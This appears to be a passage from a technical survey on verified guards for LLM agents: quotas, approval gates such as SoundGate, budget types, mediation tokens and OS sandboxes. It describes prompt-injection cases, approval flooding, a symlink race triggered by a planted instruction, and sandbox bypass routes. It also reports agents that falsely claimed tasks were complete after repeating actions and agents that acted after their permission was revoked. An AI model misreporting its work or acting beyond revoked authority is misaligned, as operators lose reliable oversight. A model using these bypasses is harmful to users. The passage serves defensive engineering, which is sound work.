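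Agenra's policy gives the send permission a quota of one. When the agent proposes a send, a compiled Lean program checks the quota and, if the send is permitted, adds one to a count before the mail tool runs. The count starts at zero and never decreases, even if the tool fails, and the program rejects any send that would push the count over the quota. By induction, the count never exceeds one, so at most one send reaches the mail tool.

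The policy names one directory lookup, with fixed arguments, as the source of Alice's address. A send must go to exactly the address that this lookup returned, so the model can't supply its own. If a repeated lookup returns a different address, Agenra stops accepting either address for the rest of the task. Each approval covers one exact call and works only once. If the agent edits the summary after a reviewer approves it, the agent needs a new approval. It also needs one if it produces an identical summary again, because that counts as a different summary.

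Lean proofs cover the program that makes these decisions, but they assume that the Python code that translates policies, passes on the calls and runs the tools is correct. They also assume that the tools report all their data sources and that the harness handles one call at a time, so Agenra locks out overlapping calls. The proofs can't protect against a compromised directory that returns the wrong address.

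Quotas make policy changes risky in a way that looking at single requests doesn't reveal. Suppose an agent may delete file B once and file A once, and Agenra searches the permissions in that order, charging the first that fits. Someone widens the first permission to cover either file:

| Deletions, in order | Old permissions | Widened permissions |
|---|---|---|
| B, then A | both allowed | both allowed |
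| A, then B | both allowed | A allowed, B refused |
| A, then A | second refused | both allowed |

Under the widened permissions, deleting A uses up the permission that B needs. The change breaks a legitimate workflow and allows a repeated deletion. Shivakumar and colleagues proved that certain changes, such as raising a quota, never break a working workflow. They tested their checks on 51 changes that they wrote themselves. The checks approved all 21 that preserved every workflow and none of the 30 that broke one. Preserving workflows doesn't guarantee safety. For example, raising the quota for sending the report from one to two breaks no workflow, but it lets the agent send a second approved message.

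### Trusting records instead of the model

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop whose agent reads a planted note with instructions to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card and a claim that the customer has approved. LEANGUARD, a Lean program that checks each tool call, ignores this claim and uses a snapshot of the shop's database and its own log. These show that the card isn't on the customer's account and that the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange. A real confirmation is valid once, for one exact action, and only while the relevant records stay the same. LEANGUARD also records each permitted call before the tool runs, so the agent can't repeat a single-use operation while its outcome is unknown.

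LEANGUARD's rules can refer to past events, as Dogwood's can. Sankar and colleagues gave these rules a separate mathematical meaning in temporal logic, a logic for statements about sequences of events. They proved that the program's answer agrees with that meaning for every possible history. The theorem also covers errors. If a relevant rule fails to evaluate, LEANGUARD refuses the call, whereas Cedar ignores the rule.

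An experiment tested LEANGUARD with five of Alibaba's Qwen models on 278 customer-service tasks. Without a guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With LEANGUARD they carried out none, which follows from its design. Task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when the agent was told which rule it had broken, though that difference could be due to chance. It fell to 68.9% when the agent was told only that the call had been refused. A second model stood in for the customer's confirmation screen, so the experiment didn't test whether real customers understand what they are confirming.

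On a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents had no permission to change anything in that test, so they failed most tasks that involved a booking or a trade. Telecom support tasks rarely require changes, so success on harmless tasks stayed at about 75% there, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

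### A budget that Rust will not copy

Rust's type system can enforce part of a limit. The contract of the verified function `charge` doesn't stop two parts of a program from starting with the same running total. If 400 of 500 has already been used, two helper agents can each call `charge(400, 80, 500)`. Both calls satisfy the contract and return 480, but the true total is 560.

Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, avoids this by making the remaining money a value that has a single owner. A simplified version looks like this:

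```rust
pub struct Budget { left: u64 }   // cannot be cloned or copied

impl Budget {
    pub fn spend(self, cost: u64) -> Result<Budget, Budget> {
        match self.left.checked_sub(cost) {
            Some(left) => Ok(Budget { left }),
            None => Err(self),
        }
    }

    pub fn split(self, first: u64) -> Result<(Budget, Budget), Budget> {
        match self.left.checked_sub(first) {
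            Some(rest) => Ok((Budget { left: first }, Budget { left: rest })),
            None => Err(self),
        }
    }
}
```

Both functions take `self` by value, which uses up the old budget. `checked_sub` subtracts, or returns `None` if the result would be negative. Code that gives the same budget to two helpers doesn't compile:

```rust
start_helper(budget);
start_helper(budget);   // error: use of moved value
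```

The programmer has to call `split` and give each helper its own share. The amount spent plus the amounts in all existing budgets then never exceeds the starting sum. Spending moves money from a budget to the amount spent, splitting divides a budget without changing the total, and discarding a budget leaves its money unspent. In Khan's library, only approved code can create a new budget.

The library is about 1,180 lines of Rust with no unsafe code. The compiler rejects all nine small test programs that misuse a budget, for instance by spending it twice. It guarantees only that code can't duplicate a budget. The cap depends on ordinary subtraction at run time, and Khan leaves open whether the cap can be proved to hold in the compiled program.

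A careful programmer can get the same result without these types. Khan reproduced a race in which several helpers spend from one budget at once. An unprotected Python version overspent in all 30 runs, while a Python counter with a lock never did. Rust's advantage is that the careless version doesn't compile. Of 110 reports in Khan's catalogue of runaway agent spending and missing budget controls, 11 involved helpers multiplying the cost. But none of the 21 projects it covers is written in Rust.

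The program also has to estimate the cost of each model call before making it. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, so an agent may have to stop while much of its money is unspent. For reasoning models the estimate can be too low, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the requested output limit doesn't cover. Rust's ownership rules apply only within one process, so agents running on several machines need a shared service to track spending.

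## What can be proved about approvals, cancellations and retries?

A quota limits how often an agent may act. An approval makes a single action wait for a person, and other parts of the harness may keep running in the meantime. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, lists four things that an operator expects:

1. While an approval is pending, none of the run's consequential actions takes place.
2. A rejected action never takes place.
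3. A run that resumes after a pause doesn't repeat an action.
4. After the operator cancels a run, or its time limit expires, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes place when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when it hands an email over for delivery. The four rules only limit what may happen and don't guarantee that an approved action will be carried out.

### What six frameworks do

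Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that supplies the loop, the approval pause and the cancel function. Khan wrote small test programs for six frameworks that ran fixed steps instead of a model, and logged when each action happened.

| Framework | Another action runs while approval is pending | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after a cancel | Action lands after a timeout |
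|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | yes | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | yes | no | yes | yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | yes | no | yes | no |
| CrewAI | asks only after the action | not tested | yes | yes, before it reports the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The leak during approval has the same cause in all these frameworks. They run independent branches of a step at the same time, and waiting for approval suspends only the branch that needs it. Suppose an agent requests a refund and an email announcing it in the same turn, and only the refund needs approval. The email goes out while the refund waits, and the operator then rejects the refund.

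Khan also ran 1,000 random workflows on LangGraph. All 577 actions in the same step as the approval ran during the pause, but none of the 331 parallel actions in later steps or the 363 actions guarded by the approval did. Whether the leak breaks a promise depends on whether "pause" covers the neighbouring branches, and Khan notes that LangGraph's documentation describes pausing the execution of the whole graph.

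LangGraph can repeat actions because of the way it resumes after a pause. According to documentation from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a node (one step of the workflow) restarts from its beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested a node that contained both a finished edit and an edit awaiting approval, an arrangement that LangGraph's documentation warns against. After the approval, the node made the finished edit again and the project no longer compiled. The same study reproduced a case in which Deep Agents, another agent harness, carried out an action after receiving a rejection of it.

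Approvals can also get lost. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in Google's Agent Development Kit, only one of two parallel actions ran when both were approved in one reply. This happened in all three tasks with each of three models. Approving the actions in separate replies worked.

Cancelled actions still take effect because the cancellation doesn't reach a tool running on its own thread. The problem is worse in JavaScript, where nothing can interrupt an operation that has already started.

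### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can occur only when a model requests several actions in one turn. On ten tasks that Khan wrote, with 100 runs each, GPT-4o requested a consequential action together with a harmless lookup in 14% of runs. The rate was 8% for Llama 3.3 70B, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

Khan then ran four live models on LangGraph through the three tasks most likely to cause a leak. The consequential action happened during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. When the same action had to pass through SoundGate, a gate Khan wrote in Rust, it happened during the pause in none of 1,200 runs.

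The 215 runs provide little evidence about correctly placed approvals. The models had paired the consequential action only with lookups, but the test program put that action on one branch and the approval on the other. An approval directly before the action would have held it, as the random workflows show.

Turns with two consequential actions are better evidence of a practical problem. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o requested two or more changes at once in 9 of the 52 turns in which it requested any, while Claude never requested more than one at once. On five tasks chosen because they need two changes, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o requested both together in all 500 runs. Khan also collected 13 public bug reports about stops that failed. The reports cover repeated actions and cancelled runs that kept going, but none describes an action that ran while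 somebody was deciding.

### SoundGate

Khan argues that a framework that runs branches in parallel must make every branch with an action wait, let some actions through during the pause, or require permission for every action at a point that the step's own schedule doesn't control. SoundGate takes the last option. It runs as a separate process, and a wrapper of about 20 lines around each tool submits the action to the gate and performs it only if the gate returns "release". The guarantees cover only actions that go through the wrapper, so something else has to stop tools from bypassing it.

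SoundGate identifies an action by its run and a key, such as `refund:812`, which must be the same whenever the framework replays the same action. It keeps sets of released, rejected and pending actions and a set of cancelled runs. In simplified form, a submission goes through these checks:

```rust
fn submit(&mut self, run: Run, key: Key, needs_approval: bool) -> Verdict {
    if self.cancelled.contains(&run) { return RefusedCancelled; }
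    let id = (run, key);
    if self.released.contains(&id) { return RefusedDuplicate; }
    if self.rejected.contains(&id) { return RefusedRejected; }
    if self.pending.contains(&id)  { return Held; }
    if needs_approval {
        self.pending.insert(id);
        return Held;
    }
    self.released.insert(id);
    Release
}
```

A decision removes the action from the pending set and puts it in the released or the rejected set. Cancelling a run marks it as cancelled and drops its pending actions. Two runs that both want to refund order 812 would go as follows:

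| Event | Answer | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 submits `refund:812` | held | run 1's refund pending |
| The operator rejects it | refused | run 1's refund rejected |
| Run 1 submits it again | refused, rejected | unchanged |
| Run 2 submits `refund:812` | held | run 2's refund pending |
| The operator approves it | release | run 2's refund released |
| Run 2 resumes and submits it again | refused, duplicate | unchanged |
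| The operator cancels run 2 | | run 2 cancelled |
| A leftover thread of run 2 submits `email:alice` | refused, cancelled | unchanged |

The cancellation check has to come first because SoundGate deletes the records of individual actions when a run closes, to save memory. After that, only the mark on the run itself can stop a late thread from repeating one of those actions.

### Why the key alone is unsound

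If the gate identified actions by key alone, a rejection in run 1 would also block run 2's refund, which may be legitimate. After a refund was released in one run, the gate would block the same refund in every other run as a duplicate.

Pending actions are more dangerous. If both runs submit `refund:812` before the operator decides, the second entry silently replaces the first. The operator may then read run 1's request, click "approve" and unknowingly release run 2's. Khan keeps these cases as regression tests.

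Adding the run doesn't tie an approval to the action's arguments, because a submission to SoundGate doesn't include them. Under the key `refund:812`, an approval of a $40 refund could release one for $400 if the amount changed while the request was pending. Khan suggests hashing the arguments as one way to produce keys. A changed amount would then produce a new key and a new request for approval. Khan's own integrations use named keys.

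SoundGate can't recognise a replayed action as a duplicate if the framework creates a new call identifier for each replay and the wrapper uses that identifier as the key.

### What the proofs and tests cover

Khan checked SoundGate in five ways. Two use TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them. TLC explores all the states of such a description up to a fixed size, and TLAPS checks proofs about descriptions of any size.

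| Method | What it examined | Scope | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verus | A model that mirrors the Rust logic | One operation at a time | 11 items verified |
| TLC | A TLA+ model | Every order of operations, up to 4 runs with 3 keys each | 74,805,201 states, no violation |
| TLAPS | The same TLA+ model | Any number of runs and keys | 68 of 68 proof steps checked |
| Loom | The deployed Rust code | Every interleaving of two threads in three small tests | No failures |
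| Differential testing | The deployed Rust code against the Verus model | 12 million random operations | No disagreement |

The TLAPS proof uses the invariant that no action is both released and rejected, a pending action is neither, and a closed run keeps no records of its actions. When the operator approves an action, the action moves from the pending set to the released set. Because it was pending, it wasn't in the rejected set, so it isn't in both sets now. A similar argument for every other kind of step shows that the invariant always holds.

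TLC's state count is 93⁴ = 74,805,201, because there are four runs with 93 possible states each. With three keys, an open run has 4³ = 64 states, because each key is unused, pending, released or rejected. A cancelled run has no pending actions, which leaves 3³ = 27. A closed run has two, depending on whether somebody cancelled it first. The counts for the four runs multiply because no run's records restrict another's, which is the benefit of including the run in the identity.

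Loom tests the gate when threads compete for it. In one test, two decisions about the same held action arrive at once, and exactly one gets a release in every interleaving.

The random operations used 8 runs with 6 keys each. They produced no disagreement in 12 million operations, so with 95% confidence, fewer than about 1 in 4 million operations of this kind would produce one. Khan also compared the code with the model on every possible step for two runs with two keys, which covers 20 operations in each of 729 states. To test whether the checks could detect faults, Khan planted five in the gate. The exhaustive comparison caught four, and Loom caught the fifth, which matters only when a decision races with a cancellation.

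### Two defects and a failed attempt

One defect occurred when a wrapper resubmitted a held action with `needs_approval` set to false. SoundGate released the action without a decision but kept the old pending entry, so a later approval released it a second time. Random testing found the defect, and the fix was to answer "held" whenever the action is already pending. The algorithm printed in the paper omits that check, so a gate reimplemented from it would again release the action without a decision.

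The other defect appeared when an operator rejected an action that SoundGate had already released. The gate then also recorded the action as rejected, although it may already have happened. TLC found this violation of the invariant, and Verus flagged the same step. SoundGate now refuses any late decision. Elsewhere, the paper describes two different defects, one about reused keys and one about the order of clean-up, so there may have been more than two in total.

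Khan also tried to check the deployed Rust code directly with Kani. SoundGate stores its records in the standard library's hash tables, and Kani got stuck unrolling the library's code before it reached the gate's own logic. The proofs are therefore about models of the deployed code, though the code itself has been tested extensively.

SoundGate has no proof comparable to those Khan completed about Rust code in an earlier project. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) uses Verus to prove that three Rust runtimes for agents with shared memory refine their abstract state machines. The runtimes prevent cases such as an agent booking a flight for 14 June after the user has changed the date to 21 June. The proofs rest on two axioms and on the assumption that Rust's standard lock works correctly.

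### What the person approved

A gate can enforce a decision perfectly even if the person who made it misunderstood the request. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) describe an agent that should email a report to the user's boss but secretly blind-copies an attacker. They showed the request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when given the agent's own description and refused it when given a summary generated from the actual call.

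Kodathala and colleagues also examined how agent frameworks handle approvals. In four of the eight cases they could measure, somebody could change the action after approval. In five, an approved action ran twice if somebody restored an earlier saved state.

The ASU gateway computes a digest (a short fingerprint) of the exact call, has the user's phone sign it, and executes only the stored call. Proofs in Tamarin, a prover for security protocols, show that an approval is valid only for the call it was given for and works only once. The proofs cover a model of the protocol under three stated assumptions, and they don't ensure that the person pays attention. When the agent flooded a simulated human approver with requests, the attack still succeeded 45% to 60% of the time.

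### Retrying when the answer is missing

Suppose SoundGate releases a payment, the tool sends it, and the connection times out. If the agent retries with the same key, the gate blocks the retry. This prevents a second payment, but if the original request was lost, the customer is never charged. If the agent uses a new key, the gate may allow the retry, and the customer may be charged twice.

Checking the account before retrying doesn't always prevent a duplicate payment. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves this by comparing two situations. In one, the original request was lost. In the other, it is delayed and will take effect later. Until then, the agent sees a timeout and no payment on the account in both situations. An agent that always finishes the job in the first situation must eventually resend the payment. If the delay in the second is long enough, the agent resends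 there too, and both payments go through. Waiting before checking works only if somebody knows the longest possible delay.

The remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that the service itself uses to execute a request at most once, so the agent can repeat the request with the same key until it gets an answer. Li proves both results in short arguments on paper.

Li also tested nine models on simulated services. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the strongest models repeated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they checked first. When the request was still on its way, they repeated it in 56% of runs. Letting every service accept keys cut the overall repeat rate from 28% to 4%, and the remaining cases came from agents that left out the key or changed it. The harness can prevent those by attaching the key itself. The harness also shouldn't rely on the agent's report,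 since agents said the task was complete in 90% of runs where they had repeated an action.

### Permission that lapses before the action

An approval can also expire or lose its basis before the action takes place. In an example from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), an agent prepares a software deployment, and its only approval is then revoked. A check that the software and the target haven't changed still passes, so the deployment goes ahead.

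SoundGate would catch this only if the operator cancelled the run or rejected the action before its release. The system in *Right to History* (2026) is stricter. When a person approves a held action, the system reruns all of its permission checks on it, because permissions may have changed during the wait.

Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security fixes in the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments hidden from the user. In the other five, the approval still applied after something had changed, for instance when somebody rewrote an approved script before it ran.

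Under the proposed rule, the service may apply an action only if it finds a complete justification at that moment. The approval must still be in force and name that exact action. The facts it was based on must still be true, any steps the action depends on must be finished, and nobody may have cancelled this branch of the work.

A single justification has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose approval 3 was given for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and approval 4, given for version 8, is then revoked. A program that checks the conditions separately finds that approval 3 is in force and that the record from approval 4 matches the current version, so it allows a change that nobody currently approves. The rule blocks the change because neither approval meets both conditions.

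Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean that every action applied under this rule had a complete and current justification. The proof assumes that the service checks and acts in one indivisible step, that no action bypasses it, and that the policy lists every fact that matters. The proof covers a model, and the services in the experiments are Python programs with no proof that they match it.

Checking an approval and making the change in one indivisible step is hard when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. Here the approval service issues a reservation that works once, for one exact action, within a time limit τ. If each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the clock errors can add up to 2ε, so the action happens at most τ + 2ε after the reservation was issued. Revoking the approval during that time does not stop the action.

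Telling the agent that permission has been revoked reduces unauthorised actions but doesn't prevent them all. In 36 test cases where permission lapsed without notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 25 tasks through an unauthorised action, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 and Gemma 4 31B completed 34. When the agent received a notice, the numbers fell to 1, 0 and 10. A notice can't help if permission lapses after the model's last turn. LangChain's approval feature doesn't check permission again before it runs an approved call, and in tests of this kind it applied all 28 unauthorised changes. With that check added, the system refused all 28.

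The check also blocks some changes that a person might consider harmless. For example, when a reviewer approved two changes to the same ticket at once, the first change advanced the ticket's version and invalidated the approval for the second.

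## What stops an agent from going around the check?

SoundGate can hold back only the actions that a tool submits to it, and Cedar decides only the requests that reach it. Every theorem so far assumes complete mediation, meaning that no action reaches the outside world without passing the check. The PocketFlow proof needs this assumption for its result about the mathematical harness to apply to the running one. The Rust example needs it too, because Verus proves only that `one_round` never opens a path outside `/work`. A colleague could still add another function that reads files directly, or an agent could run `cat` in a shell.

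Programmers can use Rust's types or the operating system to make sure that every action goes through the check. With types, the function that performs the action can require a token that only the check can create. The operating system can block every route to the action except the one through the check. The types add almost no run-time overhead, but they restrict only the Rust code that the compiler processes. The operating system also restricts the scripts and shell commands that an agent writes.

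### A token that only the check can create

The earlier version of `open_and_read` had a precondition, which callers outside Verus could ignore. A type with a private field closes that hole:

```rust
mod gate {
    pub struct Pass { path: Vec<Part> }   // the field is private

    pub fn check(path: Vec<Part>) -> Option<Pass> {
        if allowed(&path) { Some(Pass { path }) } else { None }
    }

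    pub fn open_and_read(pass: Pass) -> String {
        read_from_disk(&pass.path)
    }
}
```

Code outside the module `gate` can hold a `Pass` but cannot build one:

```rust
let forged = gate::Pass { path: secret };   // error: field `path` is private
```

Code that calls `open_and_read` must have a `Pass`, and only `check` creates one, after `allowed` has returned true. This requirement and the postcondition proved for `allowed` ensure that every read through the gate satisfies `inside_work`. To confirm that no code skips the check, a reviewer has to read only the lines inside `gate`, however large the rest of the program grows.

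The `Pass` also holds the path that `check` examined, so the gate can't check one path and then read another. An empty token would show only that some check had succeeded. Because `open_and_read` takes the `Pass` by value and the type can't be copied, each check allows one read, as with Khan's budgets.

All this holds for safe Rust, but unsafe code can make a value of any type, including a `Pass`, out of raw memory. *safeL4* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2027) applies the same idea to a whole operating-system kernel and has the same limit. The experimental kernel uses Rust references as capabilities, which are permissions that a program can hold and pass on but not forge, so it requires all code in its isolated domains to be safe Rust. The design is meant to improve speed. The verified kernel seL4 keeps capabilities in its own protected memory, and one access to a kernel object takes 379 processor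 cycles on a Raspberry Pi, 139 of them for switching in and out of the kernel. The basic operations of safeL4 run 1.9 times as fast on average.

Isolation by types is faster than hardware isolation, but it requires trusting the compiler and the standard library as well as the processor. Plain Rust references also can't be revoked when they are used as capabilities. Xu and colleagues add a tree that records which capability came from which, so that the kernel can revoke a capability later. The `Pass` type has no such mechanism, so if an operator cancels a run after `check` has issued a `Pass`, the holder can still use it.

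The token guards only one function. Any other code in the program can still call `std::fs::read` from Rust's standard library, which requires no token.

### Nucleus and its 146 call sites

Nucleus, an open-source Rust runtime for untrusted agents, has this gap. Its documented goal is that no external side effect occurs unless Nucleus mediates it and a policy authorises it, and that the policy never loosens during a run. The project lists what it has proved towards that goal and what is missing.

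Much of the proved part concerns information-flow labels like those in Tether. According to Nucleus' *Verified Claims*, Lean theorems show that joining labels gives the same result regardless of order or grouping, and that joining a label with itself changes nothing. Other theorems show that anything mixed with secret data is secret, and anything mixed with adversarial content is adversarial. Only one reset function, which requires human authority, can lower a session's recorded contamination.

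Permissions have an algebra too. Each of 13 capabilities, such as reading files or running shell commands, has a level, with Never < LowRisk < Always. Write a ∧ b for the lower of two levels. Nucleus defines a ⇒ b as the highest level x for which x ∧ a ≤ b. In practical terms, if a task already runs under limit a, then a ⇒ b is the loosest further limit that keeps the task within b. For three ordered levels it works out as:

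```
a ⇒ b  =  Always   if a ≤ b
a ⇒ b  =  b        if a > b
```

If a ≤ b, the existing limit is tight enough, so the further limit can be Always. If a > b, the lower of x and a is at most b only when x is at most b. The law behind the definition is that x ∧ a ≤ b exactly when x ≤ (a ⇒ b). Since x, a and b each have three possible values, Lean checks all 3³ = 27 cases. Full sets of permissions are compared one capability at a time, so the law also holds for them.

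Kani checks the same kind of law on the Rust implementation. It usually checks loops only up to a set number of passes, but this limit matters little here because the sets of levels and labels are finite and, according to Nucleus, the harnesses cover them completely.

When an agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out at the same time, Nucleus requires approval for any operation that could send data out. The developers expected this rule to be monotone, meaning that adding permissions to a profile would never reduce what it could do without approval. When they tried to prove this, they found a counterexample that tests had missed. A coding profile that can read files and run shell commands, but has no web access, can run those commands without approval. If it is also given web access, every shell command needs approval. The rule works as its designers intend, but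 it means that a profile with fewer permissions can sometimes do more without approval.

When a build job on GitHub asks for access, Nucleus turns the job's details into an identifier and replaces forbidden characters with hyphens. A Lean proof about code that Aeneas translated from Rust shows that the filter accepts exactly the permitted characters, for all 256 byte values. In another negative result, the project proved that the replacement loses information, so `refs/heads/x` and `refs-heads-x` get the same identifier. Nucleus therefore bases its decisions on the original verified details, not the identifier. The translated Rust is a mirror of the production function, and random tests check that the two agree.

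| Claim | Evidence | What the claim still depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Combining labels never loosens them | Lean theorems, Kani harnesses | Correct labels at the source |
| Permissions obey the algebra | Lean theorems, Kani harnesses | The 13 capabilities being the right ones |
| No effect in the runtime without a check | Rust's privacy rules and a test | The check being correct |
| Secret data never reaches a public destination | Rust types, 21 unit tests | Correct labels at the source |

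Nucleus enforces the third claim with a token called `DischargedBundle`. Functions that write files, fetch pages or run commands require this token. It has a private field, so other code can't construct it directly and can get one only from a successful call to `preflight_action()`. One test contains code that tries to forge the token, and it passes only if that code fails to compile. The project's servers reject any change that breaks this test or one of the proofs.

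The verified core is 10,000 to 15,000 lines, surrounded by about 70,000 lines of ordinary Rust. The project planned to compare the Rust engine with the Lean model on random inputs, as AWS does for Cedar, but had not yet done so. It had tried Verus but dropped it in favour of Lean and Kani. Its proof counts differ between pages (113 Kani harnesses in the overview, 159 in the list of claims), so they are a poor measure of coverage.

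The same list of claims ends with known gaps. As of June 2026, 146 call sites in two components, the hook for Claude Code and the bridge to MCP tools, called Rust's file, process and network functions directly, bypassing the enforcing layer. The code at each site is supposed to ask the Nucleus kernel for a decision first, but no type forces it to, and according to the list, a bug at a call site could perform the action with no policy check. The stated goal was therefore unproved for the components that connect Nucleus to a real agent.

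A second gap is inside the runtime. `effects()` returns a weaker interface that checks permissions but doesn't run the full set of checks or update the record of data flow, and a developer who finds it first will use it. In Nucleus, `read_file()` also returns bytes without their label, so only run-time tracking, not the compiler, can stop a later function from sending secret text to a public destination.

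Type checking alone won't find the 146 sites, since they all compile. Clippy, Rust's standard linter, can reject named functions such as `std::fs::read` outside the gate. That would catch a colleague's careless call, but not the same call made inside a third-party library. An operating-system sandbox catches both at run time.

### Leaving one way out

Every file a program opens and every connection it makes goes through a system call. Restrictions on system calls therefore apply to programs in any language, which matters because coding agents execute arbitrary code by design, as NVIDIA's red team points out. Willison (2026), who tracks agent sandboxes on his weblog, prefers to assume a command can do anything its process is allowed to do, since lists of approved command patterns have failed repeatedly.

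A Linux process can restrict itself in two ways without administrator rights. With Landlock, it lists the folders it will read or write and the network ports it will use, and the kernel blocks access to any others. With seccomp, it installs a filter that can block whole types of system call. Every program the process starts inherits both restrictions, and no program can lift them afterwards. The seccomp filter can check only the numbers in a call, not the text that a number points to, so it can stop a process from inspecting another's memory but can't tell `/work/notes.txt` from `/etc/passwd`. Landlock can distinguish them because its rules attach to the folders themselves. A rule that allows `/work` therefore doesn't allow `/workshop`.

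*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Rust sandbox of about 7,000 lines that combines kernel rules with a supervisor outside the sandbox. Landlock and seccomp enforce rules that can be fixed in advance, such as which folders a program can read. The supervisor makes decisions that depend on what happens during the run, such as whether a program may contact a particular web address, and the kernel pauses the system call until the supervisor answers. The sandboxed program doesn't start until the supervisor is attached, and Sandlock won't run on a kernel that lacks the features it needs. Sandboxing adds about 5 milliseconds to a command's start time, so an agent can use it for every command.

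Sandlock can also give the steps of one task different restrictions. For example, one step can read private data without network access, while the next can call a web service but receives only what the first step passes to it through a pipe. Nucleus has to detect when private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out are combined, whereas separating the steps this way means that no single step has all three.

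Mediation requires closing the routes around a check and putting the check on the route that remains. AWS's Strands Box, released in October 2026 as a developer preview for Macs, does this for agents. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it runs the agent in Seatbelt, the sandbox built into macOS, and routes everything that leaves through four checkpoints: a shell interpreter, a Python interpreter, a broker for MCP tools and a gateway for network traffic. Each checkpoint queries a local engine for Dogwood policies, which refuses whatever no rule permits. Marc Brooker of AWS says the sandbox is meant to ensure that "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

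The checkpoints share one history of events, which solves a problem that Dogwood has on its own. A rule that forbids web requests after the agent has read a customer file applies whether a shell command or a Python script read the file. Other rules in AWS's examples allow `git push` only after the tests pass, or cap a payments service at $100 a day. The gateway also holds the access keys. The agent has placeholders, which the gateway replaces with the real keys as requests leave, so a planted instruction to print every stored password yields nothing useful.

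An agent can bypass the policy if its owner grants it direct access to files in a settings file. Seatbelt then restricts access to those files, but the agent's reads and writes don't reach the Dogwood engine or its history. A rule about reading customer data would fail silently if somebody had granted direct access to the folder containing that data. To keep a rule in force, the owner has to leave the files it covers off the list so that the agent reaches them through the interpreters.

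Brooker acknowledges that Strands Box relies on more trusted code than simpler sandboxes do, including complex code such as interpreters and the programs that intercept network protocols. AWS wrote that code in Rust and tested it with random inputs, but he warns that "in this space, bugs could mean bypassed policy". He describes testing and validation of this code, but no proof. Rust's ownership rules prevent memory errors in an interpreter, but the interpreter could still fail to recognise that a command reads a file.

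By contrast, scripts in AWS's Rex can reach the system only through functions that check Cedar policies. Help Net Security identifies the scripting language as Rhai. This design leaves much less to trust than a full shell does, but an agent can't use its ordinary tools, such as a compiler or a test runner, because they aren't Rhai scripts.

An agent can also act through a program that runs outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes a case that Codex's default profile permits. The agent changes a code-formatting package inside the project folder, where it is allowed to write. When the user later saves a file, the editor runs the altered package outside the sandbox with the user's own permissions. The default profile also allows broad reading, because compilers need files from all over the machine, so it wouldn't enforce the rule about `/work` that `read_file` started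 with. An owner who wants that rule has to choose a stricter profile.

### When the path changes after the check

Even with one way out, `read_file` can go wrong between deciding and acting. The verified `allowed` works on names, while a read works on whatever the disk holds at that moment. Suppose an agent also has a shell, and a planted instruction makes it start a program in the background:

| Step | Harness | Background program | `/work/notes.txt` is |
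|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks `/work/notes.txt` and allows it | | an ordinary file |
| 2 | | Replaces the file with a link | a link to a private key |
| 3 | Opens `/work/notes.txt` and reads | | a link to a private key |

The harness returns the private key even though every line of `allowed` is correct. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. Following links before the check, as Anthropic's engineers advise, handles a link that already exists at step 1 but not one that appears at step 2. The attacker can repeat the swap thousands of times and needs to succeed only once.

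The remedy begins with the file descriptor, a small number that the kernel returns when a program opens a file. The descriptor refers to the opened file and not to its name, so if someone then renames the file or puts a link in its place, reads through the descriptor still reach the file that the program opened.

So the harness should open first and use only the descriptor afterwards. It also has to know that what it opened lies inside `/work`, and asking for the path again would reopen the race. Linux has a system call, `openat2`, that takes a descriptor for a folder and a path relative to it, with an option to refuse any path that leads out of the folder. The kernel applies the rule at each step as it walks along the path, whether the way out is a `..` or a link. With a small wrapper around that call, the tool becomes:

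```rust
let root = open_folder("/work")?;              // once, at start-up
let file = open_beneath(&root, "notes.txt")?;  // the kernel resolves and checks
let text = read_all(&file)?;                   // uses the descriptor only
```

Checking and opening are now one operation, so the background program cannot act between them. In a Verus proof, `open_beneath` would be an `external_body` function whose contract states that the opened file was under the folder when it was opened. The harness now needs `allowed` only to give a clear refusal, not for safety. The proof is shorter because the kernel enforces the folder restriction, and the kernel was already in the trusted base.

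The specification also needs a small change. It required the file to be inside `/work` when the tool reads it, but somebody could move the file elsewhere between the harness opening it and reading it, and the descriptor would still work. The tool can guarantee only that the file was inside `/work` when the tool opened it. This is a different theorem, but it is close enough for most owners.

Hard links are still a way around the check. The kernel treats all of a file's names alike, so `openat2` opens a file through a hard link inside `/work` even if the file also has a name outside it. The system therefore has to stop the agent from creating such links, for example by denying it access to the outside folder.

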